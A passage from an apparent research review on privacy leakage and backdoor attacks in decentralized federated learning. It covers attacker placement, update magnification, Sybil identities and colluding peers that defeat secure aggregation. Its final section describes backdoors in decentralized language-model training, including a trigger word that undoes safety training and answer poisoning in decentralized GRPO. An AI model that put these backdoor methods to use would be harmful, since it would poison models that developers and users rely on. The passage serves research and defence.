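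The paper contradicts itself about whether denser graphs reduce leakage. Ji and colleagues say that leakage under secure aggregation falls as the graph becomes denser when they describe their simulations, but that protection improves as the graph becomes sparser when they discuss their image reconstructions. Applying the formula to three graphs of 36 peers supports the first statement.

| Graph | Neighbours per peer | Bits learned about each neighbour | Average over all 35 other peers |
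|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.50 | 0.029 |
| Torus | 4 | 0.21 | 0.024 |
| Complete graph | 35 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Average leakage falls by about a quarter from the ring to the complete graph, while leakage about a neighbour falls by a factor of 24. The average therefore greatly understates how much a dense graph protects a peer from a curious neighbour.

The analysis covers a single exchange of gradients, in which peers beyond the attacker's neighbours leak nothing. But El Mrini and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct those peers' data from many rounds of messages. The analysis is too pessimistic, though, in assuming that the attacker sees its neighbours' gradients directly. In D-PSGD, peers send models instead, and an attacker often does not know the starting model it needs to compute the gradient.

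Ji and colleagues criticise the earlier study by Pasquini and colleagues for assuming an honest server and relying on one kind of membership inference. The first criticism is only partly right, since Pasquini and colleagues also compare peers to a curious server. The second is stronger, because Ji and colleagues got inconsistent results when they ran two membership attacks on systems with and without a server. However, the argument that a well-connected peer can recover exact gradients does not depend on membership inference.

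### Replacing averaging with joint optimisation

In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues argue that the training method matters as much as the topology. Most decentralized systems alternate between local training and averaging. Some combine the two into one optimisation problem, in which the peers minimise their total loss while requiring linked peers to end up with the same model. They describe this approach as under-explored in practice.

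Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, analyse two such methods, ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers) and PDMM (the primal-dual method of multipliers). Both attach a pair of auxiliary variables to every link, one at each end, which push the two models towards agreement. In each round, peer $i$ computes

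$$w_i = \arg\min_{w}\ \Big( f_i(w) + \sum_{j} B_{ij}\, z_{i|j}^\top w + \frac{\rho\, d_i}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2 \Big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the peer's loss on its own data, $d_i$ is its number of neighbours, and $z_{i|j}$ is the auxiliary variable it holds for its link to peer $j$. $B_{ij}$ is +1 at one end of the link and −1 at the other, and $\rho$ controls the speed of convergence. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

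$$\nabla f_i(w_i) = -\sum_{j} B_{ij}\, z_{i|j} - \rho\, d_i\, w_i$$

Anyone who knows the model and all its auxiliary variables can compute a peer's gradient. To prevent this, the peers give the auxiliary variables random starting values and send these once, over an encrypted channel. After that, they send only the changes, unencrypted. An outsider can see the changes but not the starting values, which act as a fixed random mask over each peer's gradient.

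An attacker can remove a fixed mask by subtracting a peer's masked gradient in one round from its masked gradient in the next. The masks of linked honest peers also cancel when the attacker adds their masked gradients together. As a simplified example, suppose two honest peers have gradients of 5 and 2, with masks of +40 and −40. The attacker sees 45 and −38. If the gradients are 3 and 1 in the next round, it sees 43 and −39. It can work out that the gradients changed by −2 and −1, and that their sum was 7 and then 4, but not the gradients themselves.

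Yu and colleagues prove that these methods never leak more than a server-based system in which the attacker sees every gradient. The two leak equally if the starting values have no randomness. As the variance of the starting values grows, the masked gradients become useless to the attacker, who is left with only the differences and sums. In a test on handwritten digits, a variance of 0.00001 was enough to make the masked gradients less useful to the attacker than the differences and sums, without reducing the model's accuracy.

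Differences between consecutive gradients are harder to invert than the gradients themselves. Their signs, for instance, don't reveal the label, because subtracting one round's gradient from the next cancels the term that made the correct class's slope negative, so the attacker has to try every label. With 50 peers, each training a small network on two images, the images the attacker reconstructed from differences were consistently worse than those from full gradients. They also got worse as training went on, because consecutive gradients became more alike. Results were similar with larger networks and other image collections.

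The advantage disappears for logistic regression, which has a single linear layer. If a peer's only example is (3, 1) and its bias gradient is 0.5 in one round and 0.3 in the next, its weight gradients are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.3). The weight gradients differ by (0.6, 0.2) and the bias gradients by 0.2, and dividing the first difference by the second gives the example, (3, 1). In a test with 60 peers, the attacker's reconstruction error was the same as with a server.

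The advantage also disappears when only one honest peer is left, because the sum of the honest gradients is then that peer's gradient. An honest peer also loses it if all its neighbours collude (two attackers on a ring), because together they know every mask it uses.

The masks also require a graph with at least as many links as participants, so that some of the initial randomness persists throughout training. A server and its clients form a star, which has one link too few, so running ADMM through a server brings no benefit. A line of peers is also one link short.

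An attacker might get around the masks by adding up the differences between consecutive gradients over many rounds. The total equals the last gradient minus the first. If the final model fits the victim's data almost perfectly, the last gradient is close to zero, so the total is nearly the first gradient with its sign reversed. This works only if the victim uses the same data in every round, as the analysis assumes. The paper's main experiments invert the differences between consecutive rounds rather than their total, so they may understate the risk.

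### What any exact average reveals

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound for Decentralized Federated Learning*, derive a minimum for the leakage when peers compute the exact sum or average of their gradients. Removing the colluding peers from the graph leaves the honest ones in one or more connected groups, and the attackers can always learn the sum of the gradients in each group. If five peers form a line and the middle one is the attacker, it learns one sum for the two peers on its left and another for the two on its right.

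In a group of $m$ honest peers, the attackers learn about

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{m}{m-1}$$

bits per parameter about each member, if the values are roughly Gaussian. That is 0.5 bits in a group of two and 0.05 bits in a group of 16. An attacker gains most by taking over the peers that hold the network together. In simulations with ten peers and 15 links, the researchers let attackers take over the best-connected peers first. Networks with a few large hubs then leaked more membership information than networks with more evenly spread links.

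The same reasoning, applied to a server and its clients, partly explains the dispute. Deleting a curious client leaves the other clients connected through the server in one large group, whereas deleting a curious server leaves each client with no connection to the others.

The bound assumes an exact average, which D-PSGD does not compute because it averages only once per round among neighbours. It also assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power, so ordinary encryption can do better than the bound. For instance, secure aggregation shows a server only the clients' total, even though removing the server would cut every client off from the others.

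### Which comparison applies?

The three main studies answer different questions, so their conclusions can all hold at once.

| | Attacker among peers | Comparison with a server | Training method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | A neighbour, possibly one that chose its links | A curious client, then a curious server | Averaging models | Worse than a curious client, and potentially as bad as a curious server |
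| Ji and colleagues | One peer at a random position | A server that sees everything, or only the average | Averaging gradients | Between the two, on average |
| Yu and colleagues | Colluding peers that also read all unencrypted traffic | The attacker sees every client's gradient | ADMM or PDMM | Never worse, and sometimes better |

The last comparison depends heavily on messages being unencrypted. Yu and colleagues assume that encrypting every message would take too many resources, so an eavesdropper in the server-based system sees all the gradients even if the server is honest. If the clients encrypt their traffic and the server is honest, a curious client sees only the average, and the server-based system can leak less than the serverless one.

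Whether a particular participant is safer without a server depends on how likely the server is to be curious compared with its neighbours. Suppose that each peer has an independent 5% chance of being curious, and that any curious neighbour can exploit a victim's updates. On a torus, the chance that at least one of the victim's four neighbours is curious is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%$$

In that case, removing the server improves privacy only if it had more than a 19% chance of being curious. The threshold is 10% on a ring and 83% on a complete graph of 36 peers. These thresholds are higher if attackers can choose their neighbours.

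This example assumes a server without secure aggregation. Ji and colleagues describe their lowest-leakage case as one with a trustworthy server, but secure aggregation is designed to hide individual updates even from a curious server. By that analysis, participants who distrust a server but expect it to follow the protocol would do better to add secure aggregation than to remove the server. The analysis does not cover the more dangerous case of a server that sends out crafted models.

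### Noise that distance dilutes

Peers can also obtain differential privacy by adding noise to what they send. The simplest guarantee, local differential privacy, assumes the attacker sees every message in the network, so each peer has to add a lot of noise. But a real peer sees only the messages it receives. Network differential privacy accounts for this, and its pairwise version gives a separate limit $\varepsilon(i, j)$ on what peer $j$ can learn about peer $i$.

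*Muffliato* (2022) introduces the pairwise version and an algorithm in which each peer adds Gaussian noise to its private value, and the peers then average the noisy values by gossip. The guarantee gets stronger as the distance between two peers increases.

A calculation for one message shows why. Cyffers, Bellet and Basu (2023), in *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning*, give the privacy loss of a value with Gaussian noise as

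$$\varepsilon = \frac{\alpha \Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that one person can change the value, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\alpha$ is a parameter of this way of measuring loss (called Rényi differential privacy). A direct neighbour sees the noisy value itself. Suppose a distant peer sees only an equal average of $m$ noisy values. One person can then change the average by at most $\Delta/m$, while the noise shrinks only to $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. The loss becomes

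$$\frac{\alpha (\Delta/m)^2}{2(\sigma/\sqrt{m})^2} = \frac{\alpha \Delta^2}{2 m \sigma^2}$$

With 36 peers, it is a 36th of the neighbour's.

An attacker that collects many messages may be able to undo this dilution. On the line of four peers in the previous section, A worked out D's value from three messages. If the peers add noise only once, before they start averaging, A can use the same arithmetic to recover D's value with only D's own noise on it, as a neighbour would see it. Distance therefore helps only while the attacker cannot separate the peers' values. Adding fresh noise in every training round makes them harder to separate.

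Cyffers and colleagues extend network differential privacy to ADMM by adding Gaussian noise at every step. Their approach complements the secret masks of Yu and colleagues, which have no differential privacy guarantee and do not protect logistic regression. Cyffers and colleagues' guarantee requires updates that never move two models further apart. With suitable step sizes, this condition holds when the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, but it generally does not hold for neural networks.

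Peers can also limit what each one sees by passing around a single model. The peer holding it takes several noisy training steps and sends the result to a random neighbour, which does the same. On a torus of 36 peers, each peer holds the model for about one turn in 36 and never sees the steps taken between its turns. This makes training slower, because only one peer trains at a time.

Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*, calculate the privacy loss of this random walk more precisely. They describe privacy by the errors an attacker must make when it tries to tell whether some data were used. For Gaussian noise, an attacker that raises false alarms at a rate $a$ must miss at least a share

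$$G_\mu(a) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1 - a) - \mu\big)$$

of the true cases, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and a smaller $\mu$ means stronger privacy. With $\mu = 1$ and 5% false alarms, the attacker misses at least 74% of the cases.

Li and colleagues report that their method consistently gives a smaller bound on privacy loss than the Rényi method for the same amount of noise. Peers can therefore add less noise for a given guarantee and get a more accurate model. The guarantee can cover either a peer's whole dataset, which suits a phone, or one record, which suits a hospital. However, it only limits what a single peer learns, and colluding peers can pool what they see.

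### Noise that neighbours cancel

In an algorithm called DecoR, which Li and colleagues also analyse, neighbours agree on noise that cancels. Every pair of linked peers shares a secret source of random numbers. One adds the resulting noise to its gradient and the other subtracts it. Each peer also adds a little independent noise, so it uses

$$\tilde{g}_i = g_i + \sum_{j \in N_i} Z_{ij} + \eta_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad Z_{ij} = -Z_{ji}$$

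where $g_i$ is its clipped gradient, $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, $Z_{ij}$ is the shared noise and $\eta_i$ is the independent noise.

If four peers on a ring add shared noise with a standard deviation of 10 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total noise on one gradient is $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2 + 1^2}$, or about 14.2. The shared noise cancels in the average of all four gradients, which leaves noise of 0.5. If each peer had added only independent noise of 14.2, the average would have noise of 7.1.

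The shared noise does not disappear immediately. When peer A averages its model with those of its neighbours B and D, the noise that B and D share with C remains until further rounds of gossip cancel it. If a peer drops out after its neighbours have added their half of the noise, that half is not cancelled.

The protection also depends on who colludes. A curious neighbour can subtract the noise it shares with the victim but not the noise the victim shares with others. If all the victim's neighbours collude, only the small independent noise is left. Li and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the attacker does not know a specified set of the secrets.

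### Sending the model in pieces

Peers can also avoid adding noise by never sending anyone a whole model. In a system called Shatter, each peer splits its model into chunks and sends them through several virtual peers. A recipient gets only part of any model and does not know whose it is.

How much this helps probably depends on which parameters are in the same chunk. If a chunk contains the weights and bias of one first-layer neuron, and the recipient can work out their gradients, dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient may still reveal a training example. Du and colleagues found that gradient inversion can succeed with only a small part of a network's gradient. Recipients could also collude to try to reassemble the chunks.

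### Secure aggregation among neighbours

If each peer learns only the sum of its neighbours' updates, it can no longer compare their individual models. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that peers on a complete graph then get the same protection from passive attackers as clients with a server do.

The communication overhead is high. With 36 clients, a server receives 36 models and sends out 36 per round, for a total of 72. On a complete graph, 36 peers send 1,260 models per round, and the cryptography adds to that. A torus needs only 144, but each sum then contains few updates.

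Two colluding peers can defeat the protection entirely. The attacker links the first to the victim and some other peers, and the second to only those other peers. If the victim's update is 5 and the others are 2 and 4, then after subtracting their own contributions, the first colluder learns a sum of 11 and the second learns 6. The difference is the victim's update, 5. The cryptography works correctly in both neighbourhoods, so neither a stronger protocol nor trusted hardware would help.

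The attack can work even on a complete graph if the protocol tolerates dropouts. The second colluder pretends that the victim has gone offline and computes a sum without the victim's update. A protocol can require a minimum number of updates in every sum, but that stops the attack only if leaving out the victim's update brings the number below the minimum.

The lattice attack that Yu and colleagues published in 2026 works without such a convenient arrangement but requires far more colluders. In random graphs of 20 peers with 40 links, 14 colluding peers found all the correct weights among their candidates 72% of the time, and 16 did so 97% of the time. The attack depends on precise numbers, so truncating values to four decimal places prevented full recovery on all three datasets tested, though truncating them to eight did not.

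If each peer adds noise to its own update before the secure sum, the colluders can still separate the updates, and each update is protected only by its own noise. Adding noise to the finished sum instead disturbs the equations the attack has to solve. In a preliminary test, a version of the attack designed to tolerate errors found only 25% to 50% of the correct sets of weights, too few to recover the updates. But a peer that adds noise to its own sum knows the noise and can remove it, so the protocol has to add the noise before anyone sees the result.

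Peers can also split the noise among themselves, as clients do with secure aggregation, but small neighbourhoods leave more noise in the average. If the noise in the sum has to be 1, the average over 36 participants has noise of 1/36, or about 0.03. On a torus, only five updates go into each sum, so the local average has noise of 0.2. More neighbours would reduce the noise, but would also require more of the communication that a sparse graph avoids.

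## How does a backdoor spread from peer to peer?

A malicious peer has far more influence over its neighbours than a malicious client has over a shared model. With 36 participants, a malicious peer on a ring supplies a third of each neighbour's average, while a malicious client supplies a 36th of the server's average. But the peer's update goes directly only into its neighbours' averages, so the backdoor can spread further only through models that honest peers keep averaging and retraining.

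### One attacker on a ring

For example, 36 peers form a ring, and each round every peer averages its model with those of its two neighbours. One parameter is 0 in a clean model and 1 in the attacker's backdoored model. If the attacker sends 1 once and then follows the protocol, and honest training does not change this parameter, the attacker and its two neighbours each hold 0.33 after one round. After three rounds, the neighbours hold 0.22, the peers two hops away 0.11 and the peers three hops away 0.04. This averaging does not change the network's mean, so every peer's value approaches 1/36, or about 0.03. A server averaging all 36 models would give every peer that value in the first round.

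The outcome is very different if the attacker sends 1 in every round and ignores the models it receives. If honest training still leaves the parameter alone, every peer eventually reaches 1, however long the ring is. (A persistent client can do the same through a server.)

Usually, honest training removes some of the backdoor. Let $c$ be the fraction that each honest peer's local training undoes per round, and $s_i$ the value at peer $i$ after averaging. Once the values settle, every honest peer that is not next to the attacker satisfies

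$$s_i = \frac{1-c}{3}\,(s_{i-1} + s_i + s_{i+1})$$

On a long ring, the solution shrinks by the same factor $r$ with every hop, where

$$r + \frac{1}{r} = \frac{3}{1-c} - 1$$

If training undoes a tenth of the backdoor per round, $r$ is 0.57, and if it undoes half, $r$ is 0.21. The table gives the values at which the parameter settles and the value that all clients would get from a server under the same repeated attack.

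| Undone per round | 1 hop away | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Average of honest peers | With a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

In both rows, the four peers within two hops of the attacker are worse off than with a server, and the other 31 are better off. The average is lower on the ring because the attacker keeps poisoning two peers that already hold much of the backdoor.

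Which system is safer depends on how much of the change the backdoor needs to work. In the first row, if the backdoor needs half of the change, the attacker infects its two neighbours on the ring and nobody through the server. If 15% is enough, it infects six peers on the ring and all 35 clients through the server. Real backdoors involve many parameters, and their success does not rise in proportion to any one of them, so these figures are only a guide to the direction of the effect.

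An attacker also needs to magnify its update less on a sparse graph. Replacing a neighbour's model takes a multiplier of about 3 on the ring, compared with 36 with a server that has 36 clients. An attacker linked to all of a victim's neighbours can even cancel those neighbours' updates exactly, using the forged update that Pasquini and colleagues describe.

### What one attacker achieves in practice

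In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) tested a persistent attacker of this kind. They connected each of 16 peers to three neighbours and gave the peers non-IID shares of CIFAR-10. One peer poisoned 30% of its images and ignored all incoming updates. The attack success rate rose above 80% among its direct neighbours and reached about 60% among the other peers, which acquired the backdoor later. Even when honest peers discarded three quarters of the attacker's updates, the average success rate was 34%.

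In another run, the attacker stopped after 100 rounds, but the backdoor persisted. Its success rate fell by only about 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds and rose quickly when the attacker resumed. By the time an attacker stops, honest peers also carry the backdoor and keep passing it to one another.

Ignoring the other peers has a drawback for the attacker, because its model drifts away from theirs and lowers their accuracy. With two such attackers among the 16 peers, accuracy on normal images was 43.2%, compared with 54.7% when honest peers rejected everything the attackers sent. A peer inside the network would not know the second figure, so it might conclude that the task is hard. But the drift also makes the attacker's updates easier to pick out by their distance from the rest.

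### Choosing where to attack

Attackers do better at some positions in the graph than at others. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, studied this by simulating 60 peers, each of which learned to read handwritten digits from 5,200 images. Three malicious peers, or 5% of the total, added a trigger to half of their images and magnified their updates tenfold. A typical peer in the default graph averages about 13 models, which dilutes a malicious update, but the tenfold magnification cancels most of that dilution.

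The researchers picked the three attackers at random or by one of four measures:

- degree, the number of neighbours a peer has;
- PageRank, which is high for peers whose neighbours are themselves well connected;
- effective network size, which is high for peers that bridge separate groups;
- the clustering coefficient, the share of a peer's neighbours that are linked to each other.

They then compared attack success when the models reached a given accuracy on normal digits, since an operator might stop training there. At 90% and 93% accuracy, attackers chosen by degree, PageRank or effective network size were generally about twice as successful as attackers chosen at random. By 97% accuracy, the attack was highly successful wherever the attackers were, so good placement mainly makes the attack succeed sooner.

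Syros and colleagues also compared three families of graph.

| Graph | Typical structure | Average neighbours | Links | Longest distance between two peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (Erdős–Rényi) | Links placed by chance | 5.5 | 166 | 5 hops |
| Small-world (Watts–Strogatz) | Short paths between tightly linked groups | 12 | 360 | 3 hops |
| Scale-free (Barabási–Albert) | A few hubs and many peers with few links | 19.2 | 576 | 3 hops |

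With attackers placed by PageRank, the scale-free graph was the most vulnerable, which the researchers attributed to its hubs. A hub's update goes into the averages of many peers. Many of those peers have few other neighbours, so the hub's update also makes up a large share of each average. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of hubs, because the scale-free graph also had more than three times as many links as the random one. On all three graphs, the attack reached a 99% success rate within 200 rounds, while accuracy on normal digits was at least 95%.

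An attacker may not know the whole graph. In one test, the attacker saw only 20% of the peers, all within three hops of a random starting point, and had to choose its three victims from those. Once training had converged, the success rate was 98%, compared with 99% for an attacker who saw every peer. Attackers placed at random also did well by then, which makes the small difference less surprising.

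Syros and colleagues simulated link failures by making each peer miss up to six of its neighbours' updates. If a peer with twelve neighbours misses six honest updates, it averages 7 models instead of 13, and an attacking neighbour's share of that average grows from 1/13 to 1/7. The failures made the attack more successful early in training, when accuracy was at 80% or 90%, but made no further difference at 95% and above. Syros and colleagues suggest that an attacker could cause such failures on purpose, though they simulated only random ones.

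The attack also worked on CIFAR-10. With three malicious peers out of 30, each poisoning only 0.5% of its data, the success rate was close to 100% after about 100 rounds. In a later test, the attack still worked with one malicious peer that did not magnify its updates.

### A backdoor without an artificial pattern

Syros and colleagues used a fixed artificial pattern as the trigger. A natural trigger, such as a cough in a recording, is less conspicuous but varies from one example to the next, so the change it makes to a model may be less consistent and may fade as peers average their models. *CACTUS* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) presents an attack designed to get around this problem. In its speech task, the trigger is a cough and the target label is the word "stop".

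The attacker takes recordings of people saying "stop" and makes a second version of each with a cough mixed in. Both versions keep their correct label. The attacker then measures how the cough shifts the model's internal features, the list of numbers that the last part of the network turns into an answer. For example, if a clean "stop" has the features (2, 1) and the same recording with a cough has (2, 4), the shift is (0, 3). The attacker adds this shift to the features of a different word, say (5, 1) for "go", and trains the model to answer "stop" for the result, (5, 4). For speech, the attacker averages the shift over several recordings, so the attack depends less on how or when somebody coughs.

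The main experiments ran for 20 rounds with ten peers, three of them malicious, on a complete graph with IID data. With plain averaging, the attack's success rate on speech was 4% after 5 rounds, 31% after 10 and 95% after 20, while the five rival attacks stayed below 2%. Its success rate on speech averaged 51.2% across nine aggregation rules, most of which are defences. Accuracy on normal speech hardly changed.

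CACTUS's lead over rival attacks varies a lot by task. On text, an ordinary fixed-trigger attack did better on average than CACTUS (75.6% against 71.1%), and on records of device behaviour CACTUS was ahead by only 2.5 points. The rival attacks' near-total failure on speech is hard to reconcile with the results of Syros and colleagues, who reached 99% with 5% of the peers. The short training and the lack of tenfold magnification could both partly explain the difference.

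Feng and Stiller then varied the network for the speech task, again averaging over all nine rules.

| Network | Attack success rate, averaged over honest peers |
|---|---|
| Ring of 10, 30% malicious | 15.2% |
| Random graph of 10, four neighbours on average | 43.5% |
| Random graph of 10, six neighbours on average | 55.3% |
| Complete graph of 10 | 51.2% |
| Complete graph of 10, 10% malicious | 1.1% |
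| Complete graph of 10, 50% malicious | 81.6% |
| Complete graph of 20, 30% malicious | 33.7% |
| Complete graph of 50, 30% malicious | 6.0% |

The low figure for the ring fits the calculation above, since an attacker can't easily reach most of the ring. The drop in larger networks is harder to explain, because on a complete graph with plain averaging, 30% of the peers supply 30% of every average, whatever the size of the network. Feng and Stiller suggest that the peers' models drift further apart in bigger networks, especially if the models are large. On the device records, where the model is small, the attack did not weaken at 50 peers.

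Very uneven data cut the backdoor's success rate on speech to 11.3%, but it also cut accuracy on normal speech from 96.3% to 64.7%. Syros and colleagues had found instead that uneven data helped the attacker. They reasoned that when data is uneven, fewer honest peers hold enough correct examples of each class to outweigh magnified updates. The CACTUS attackers don't magnify their updates, and the model may have been learning too poorly to pick up their backdoor.

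### Is it harder than through a server?

Syros and colleagues say that backdoors are harder to mount among peers than through a server, because a malicious update reaches only the attacker's neighbours directly and its further spread depends on the connections beyond them. Their experiments compare peer-to-peer graphs only with one another, so they do not show whether a server would make the attack easier.

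Some later results support them. Among Feng and Stiller's ten-peer networks with the same share of attackers, the ring had the lowest average attack success. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *DBA-DFL* that success dropped significantly when the attackers were clustered in one part of the graph. They even call decentralization a defence in itself, because each peer has so few neighbours.

In *BackDFL*, by contrast, the ring was the most dangerous graph in the benchmark. Without any defence, the peak success rate of Neurotoxin ranged from 65% on a regular graph of 50 peers to 98% on a ring. However, *BackDFL* reports the success rate at the worst-affected honest peer, while Feng and Stiller average over all the honest peers. A ring can be the most vulnerable graph on the first measure and the least vulnerable on the second. In the calculation above, the attacker's neighbours hold nearly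 three times as much of the backdoor as they would with a server, while the average honest peer holds less than half as much.

The same difference complicates *BackDFL*'s direct comparison of the two systems, in which defended peers did worse than a defended server. The benchmark tests the single shared model in the server system but uses the result from the worst of the peers' many models.

Syros and colleagues seem right if the attacker wants to infect a whole sparse network with ordinary updates, but wrong if it wants to infect a particular neighbour. In a consortium of hospitals, one infected model may do enough harm. The advantage of distance also shrinks when attackers magnify their updates or have many rounds to repeat the attack.

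### Splitting the trigger among peers

A central server averages together the updates trained on every piece of a split trigger. On a sparse graph, a peer may be close to the attacker that trains on one piece and far from those that train on the others. Liu and colleagues tested this with 40 peers, ten of them malicious, and gave the attacks the same total number of altered pixels. An ordinary split trigger did worse than the complete trigger, the opposite of what Xie and colleagues had reported for a server.

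Their own attack, DBA-DFL, makes sure that all the pieces are available nearby:

1. Each attacker trains its model to give a chosen wrong answer for one unusual image, for example to call a photograph of a shark a ship.
2. The other attackers watch how strongly their own models pick up this answer over the first 100 rounds. The signal is weaker further away.
3. A separate neural network, trained beforehand on a similar system, converts the difference between two attackers' signals into an estimate of the distance between them.
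4. The attackers form groups with others nearby, split the complete trigger within each group, and reassign the pieces at random every round.

The table shows attack success rates without a defence, for D-PSGD and for Swift, a training method in which peers do not wait for one another.

| Training method | Split trigger | Complete trigger | Split within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-PSGD | 71.2% | 76.4% | 83.1% |
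| Swift | 65.6% | 78.2% | 80.1% |

With Swift, grouping gains 14.5 points over the ordinary split trigger, but the attackers could get 12.6 of those by using the complete trigger alone. With D-PSGD, grouping gains 11.9 points, of which the complete trigger gives only 5.2. The rest of the gain depends on the number of groups. On a ring with Swift, success was 81.8% with four groups but 75.2% with five, which is lower than with the complete trigger. An attacker has no obvious way to know the best number in advance. Lian and colleagues, who compared split and complete triggers through a server, likewise found that splitting can help or hurt.

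Attackers can also divide a backdoor by situation instead of by pixel. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) considers agents that learn by trial and error and exchange their policies, the rules they use to choose actions. Each malicious agent carries a fragment of the backdoor that covers only some of the states an agent can be in. A fragment is harder to notice than the whole backdoor, but an honest agent that learns from several malicious agents can end up with all of it.

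### Fake identities

All these attacks assume a certain number of malicious peers, but one attacker can control several by joining under false identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Syros and colleagues point out that this is feasible in many peer-to-peer systems, including file-sharing and video-streaming networks, and very difficult to prevent. The three attackers in their experiments could have been one person with three accounts.

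Fake identities are especially useful where peers can choose their neighbours, because the attacker can connect them all to one victim. Suppose a peer on a 36-peer torus, with four honest neighbours, also accepts links from five fake ones. It now averages ten models, including its own, and half come from the attacker. If the same five identities joined 36 honest clients on a server, they would supply five of 41 updates, or 12%. The median, Krum and similar rules need an honest majority among the models they combine, so the attacker can defeat them in one neighbourhood even though almost 90% of the network is honest.

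An attacker can add identities with little extra computation by training one poisoned model and sending it under every name. A server operator can check who is registering. Peers need some equivalent, such as a list of approved members, but whoever keeps that list becomes a central authority. This is a minor concession for a dozen hospitals, but an open network of strangers' phones or computers would lose much of its appeal.

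### Sending each neighbour something different

A peer can send every neighbour a different model, which gives an attacker several options that a malicious client lacks.

The attacker can magnify its update by a different amount for each victim. Suppose a parameter is currently 2.0 and the backdoor needs 2.5. If the honest updates roughly cancel out, a neighbour that averages three models has to receive 2.0 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, and one that averages 13 has to receive 2.0 + 13 × 0.5 = 8.5. A single update for both would miss one of the targets. The attacker can also poison only the neighbours it wants to target and behave honestly towards the others, who would then vouch for it.

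A third option is to give each neighbour a different trigger, so that neighbours who compare what they received find no shared trigger. Biswas and colleagues propose a lightweight check against this. Neighbours exchange hashes, or short fingerprints, of the models they received from the same sender. If the hashes differ, the sender is faulty or malicious. Biswas and colleagues did not test the attack or the check. The check requires that the sender's neighbours can contact each other, and it would rule out protocols like Shatter, in which honest peers deliberately send different parts of their model to different recipients.

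In tests without a defence, an attacker that moved its trigger to a new random position every round had a success rate of 49.7%, compared with 79.0% for one that kept its trigger in place. Repeatedly changing the backdoor to avoid detection also makes the backdoor harder for honest models to learn.

### Language models trained by loosely connected contributors

Large language models are expensive to train, so some projects split the work among contributors who do not know each other. These systems often have no server in the usual sense, but most do not use gossip averaging either, and a backdoor spreads through them differently.

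In one arrangement, a model's owner hands the whole model to one contributor at a time. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, ask how long a backdoor survives there. A malicious contributor's step is not diluted by any average, but later honest steps gradually erase it. Let $p$ be the chance that a step goes to a malicious contributor and $q = 1 - p$ the chance that it goes to an honest one. Suppose that $\tau$ malicious steps in a row plant the backdoor and $h$ honest steps in a row erase it. Once planted, the backdoor stays active for an average of

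$$\mu_A = \frac{1 - q^h}{p\,q^h}$$

steps. If a single honest step wipes out any partial progress, the attackers then need an average of $\mu_I = 1/p^\tau$ steps to restore it. In the long run, the backdoor is active for a fraction $\mu_A / (\mu_A + \mu_I)$ of the time.

If half the contributors are malicious and the backdoor takes five steps to plant and eleven to erase, $\mu_A$ is 4,094 and $\mu_I$ is 32, so the backdoor is active 99.2% of the time. If it instead takes ten steps to plant and six to erase, $\mu_A$ is 126 and $\mu_I$ is 1,024, and the backdoor is active 11% of the time. The result depends heavily on the assumption about partial progress. If 10% of contributors are malicious and the backdoor takes five steps to plant and eleven to erase, it is active 0.02% of the time when honest steps wipe out partial progress and 68.6% when they leave it intact.

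The accompanying experiment used a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, not a language model. With 50 of 100 contributors malicious, honest training alone did not stop the attack, which succeeded 99.5% of the time. The researchers then simulated an owner who audits 10% of the steps, catches 90% of the malicious steps among them, and afterwards picks the contributors responsible less often. This reduced the success rate to 7.2% and added about 3% to computing time. The defense requires an owner who controls the schedule and can check a step against the data behind it. Peers in decentralized learning can do neither, because nobody schedules them and their data are private.

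Contributors can also divide the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each one runs a few consecutive layers and passes the results to the next. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, describe what they believe is the first backdoor attack on such a pipeline. It targets post-training, the stage in which developers teach an already trained language model to be helpful and safe. After the attack, adding a trigger word to the input cut the share of responses in line with the model's safety training from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training. The attacker controls only part of the model, whereas a gossiping peer can alter every parameter. But no neighbour holds another version of that part, so the attacker's changes are not averaged with anyone else's.

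In a third arrangement, contributors exchange only text. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, attack a decentralized version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular way to train language models on mathematics and programming. The contributors' models write several answers to each question and share them. Every contributor then scores all the answers and trains its own model to make the better ones more likely. An answer with score $r_i$ gets the weight

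$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that question. The weakness is that one number applies to every word of the answer. If the attacker submits a correct solution with an unwanted phrase in it, honest models learn the phrase along with the mathematics.

Judging by the formula, the attack seems strongest on hard questions. Suppose the attacker supplies three of twelve answers, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Each of the attacker's answers has a weight of 1.73 if only those three are correct, but 0.58 if six of the honest answers are correct as well.

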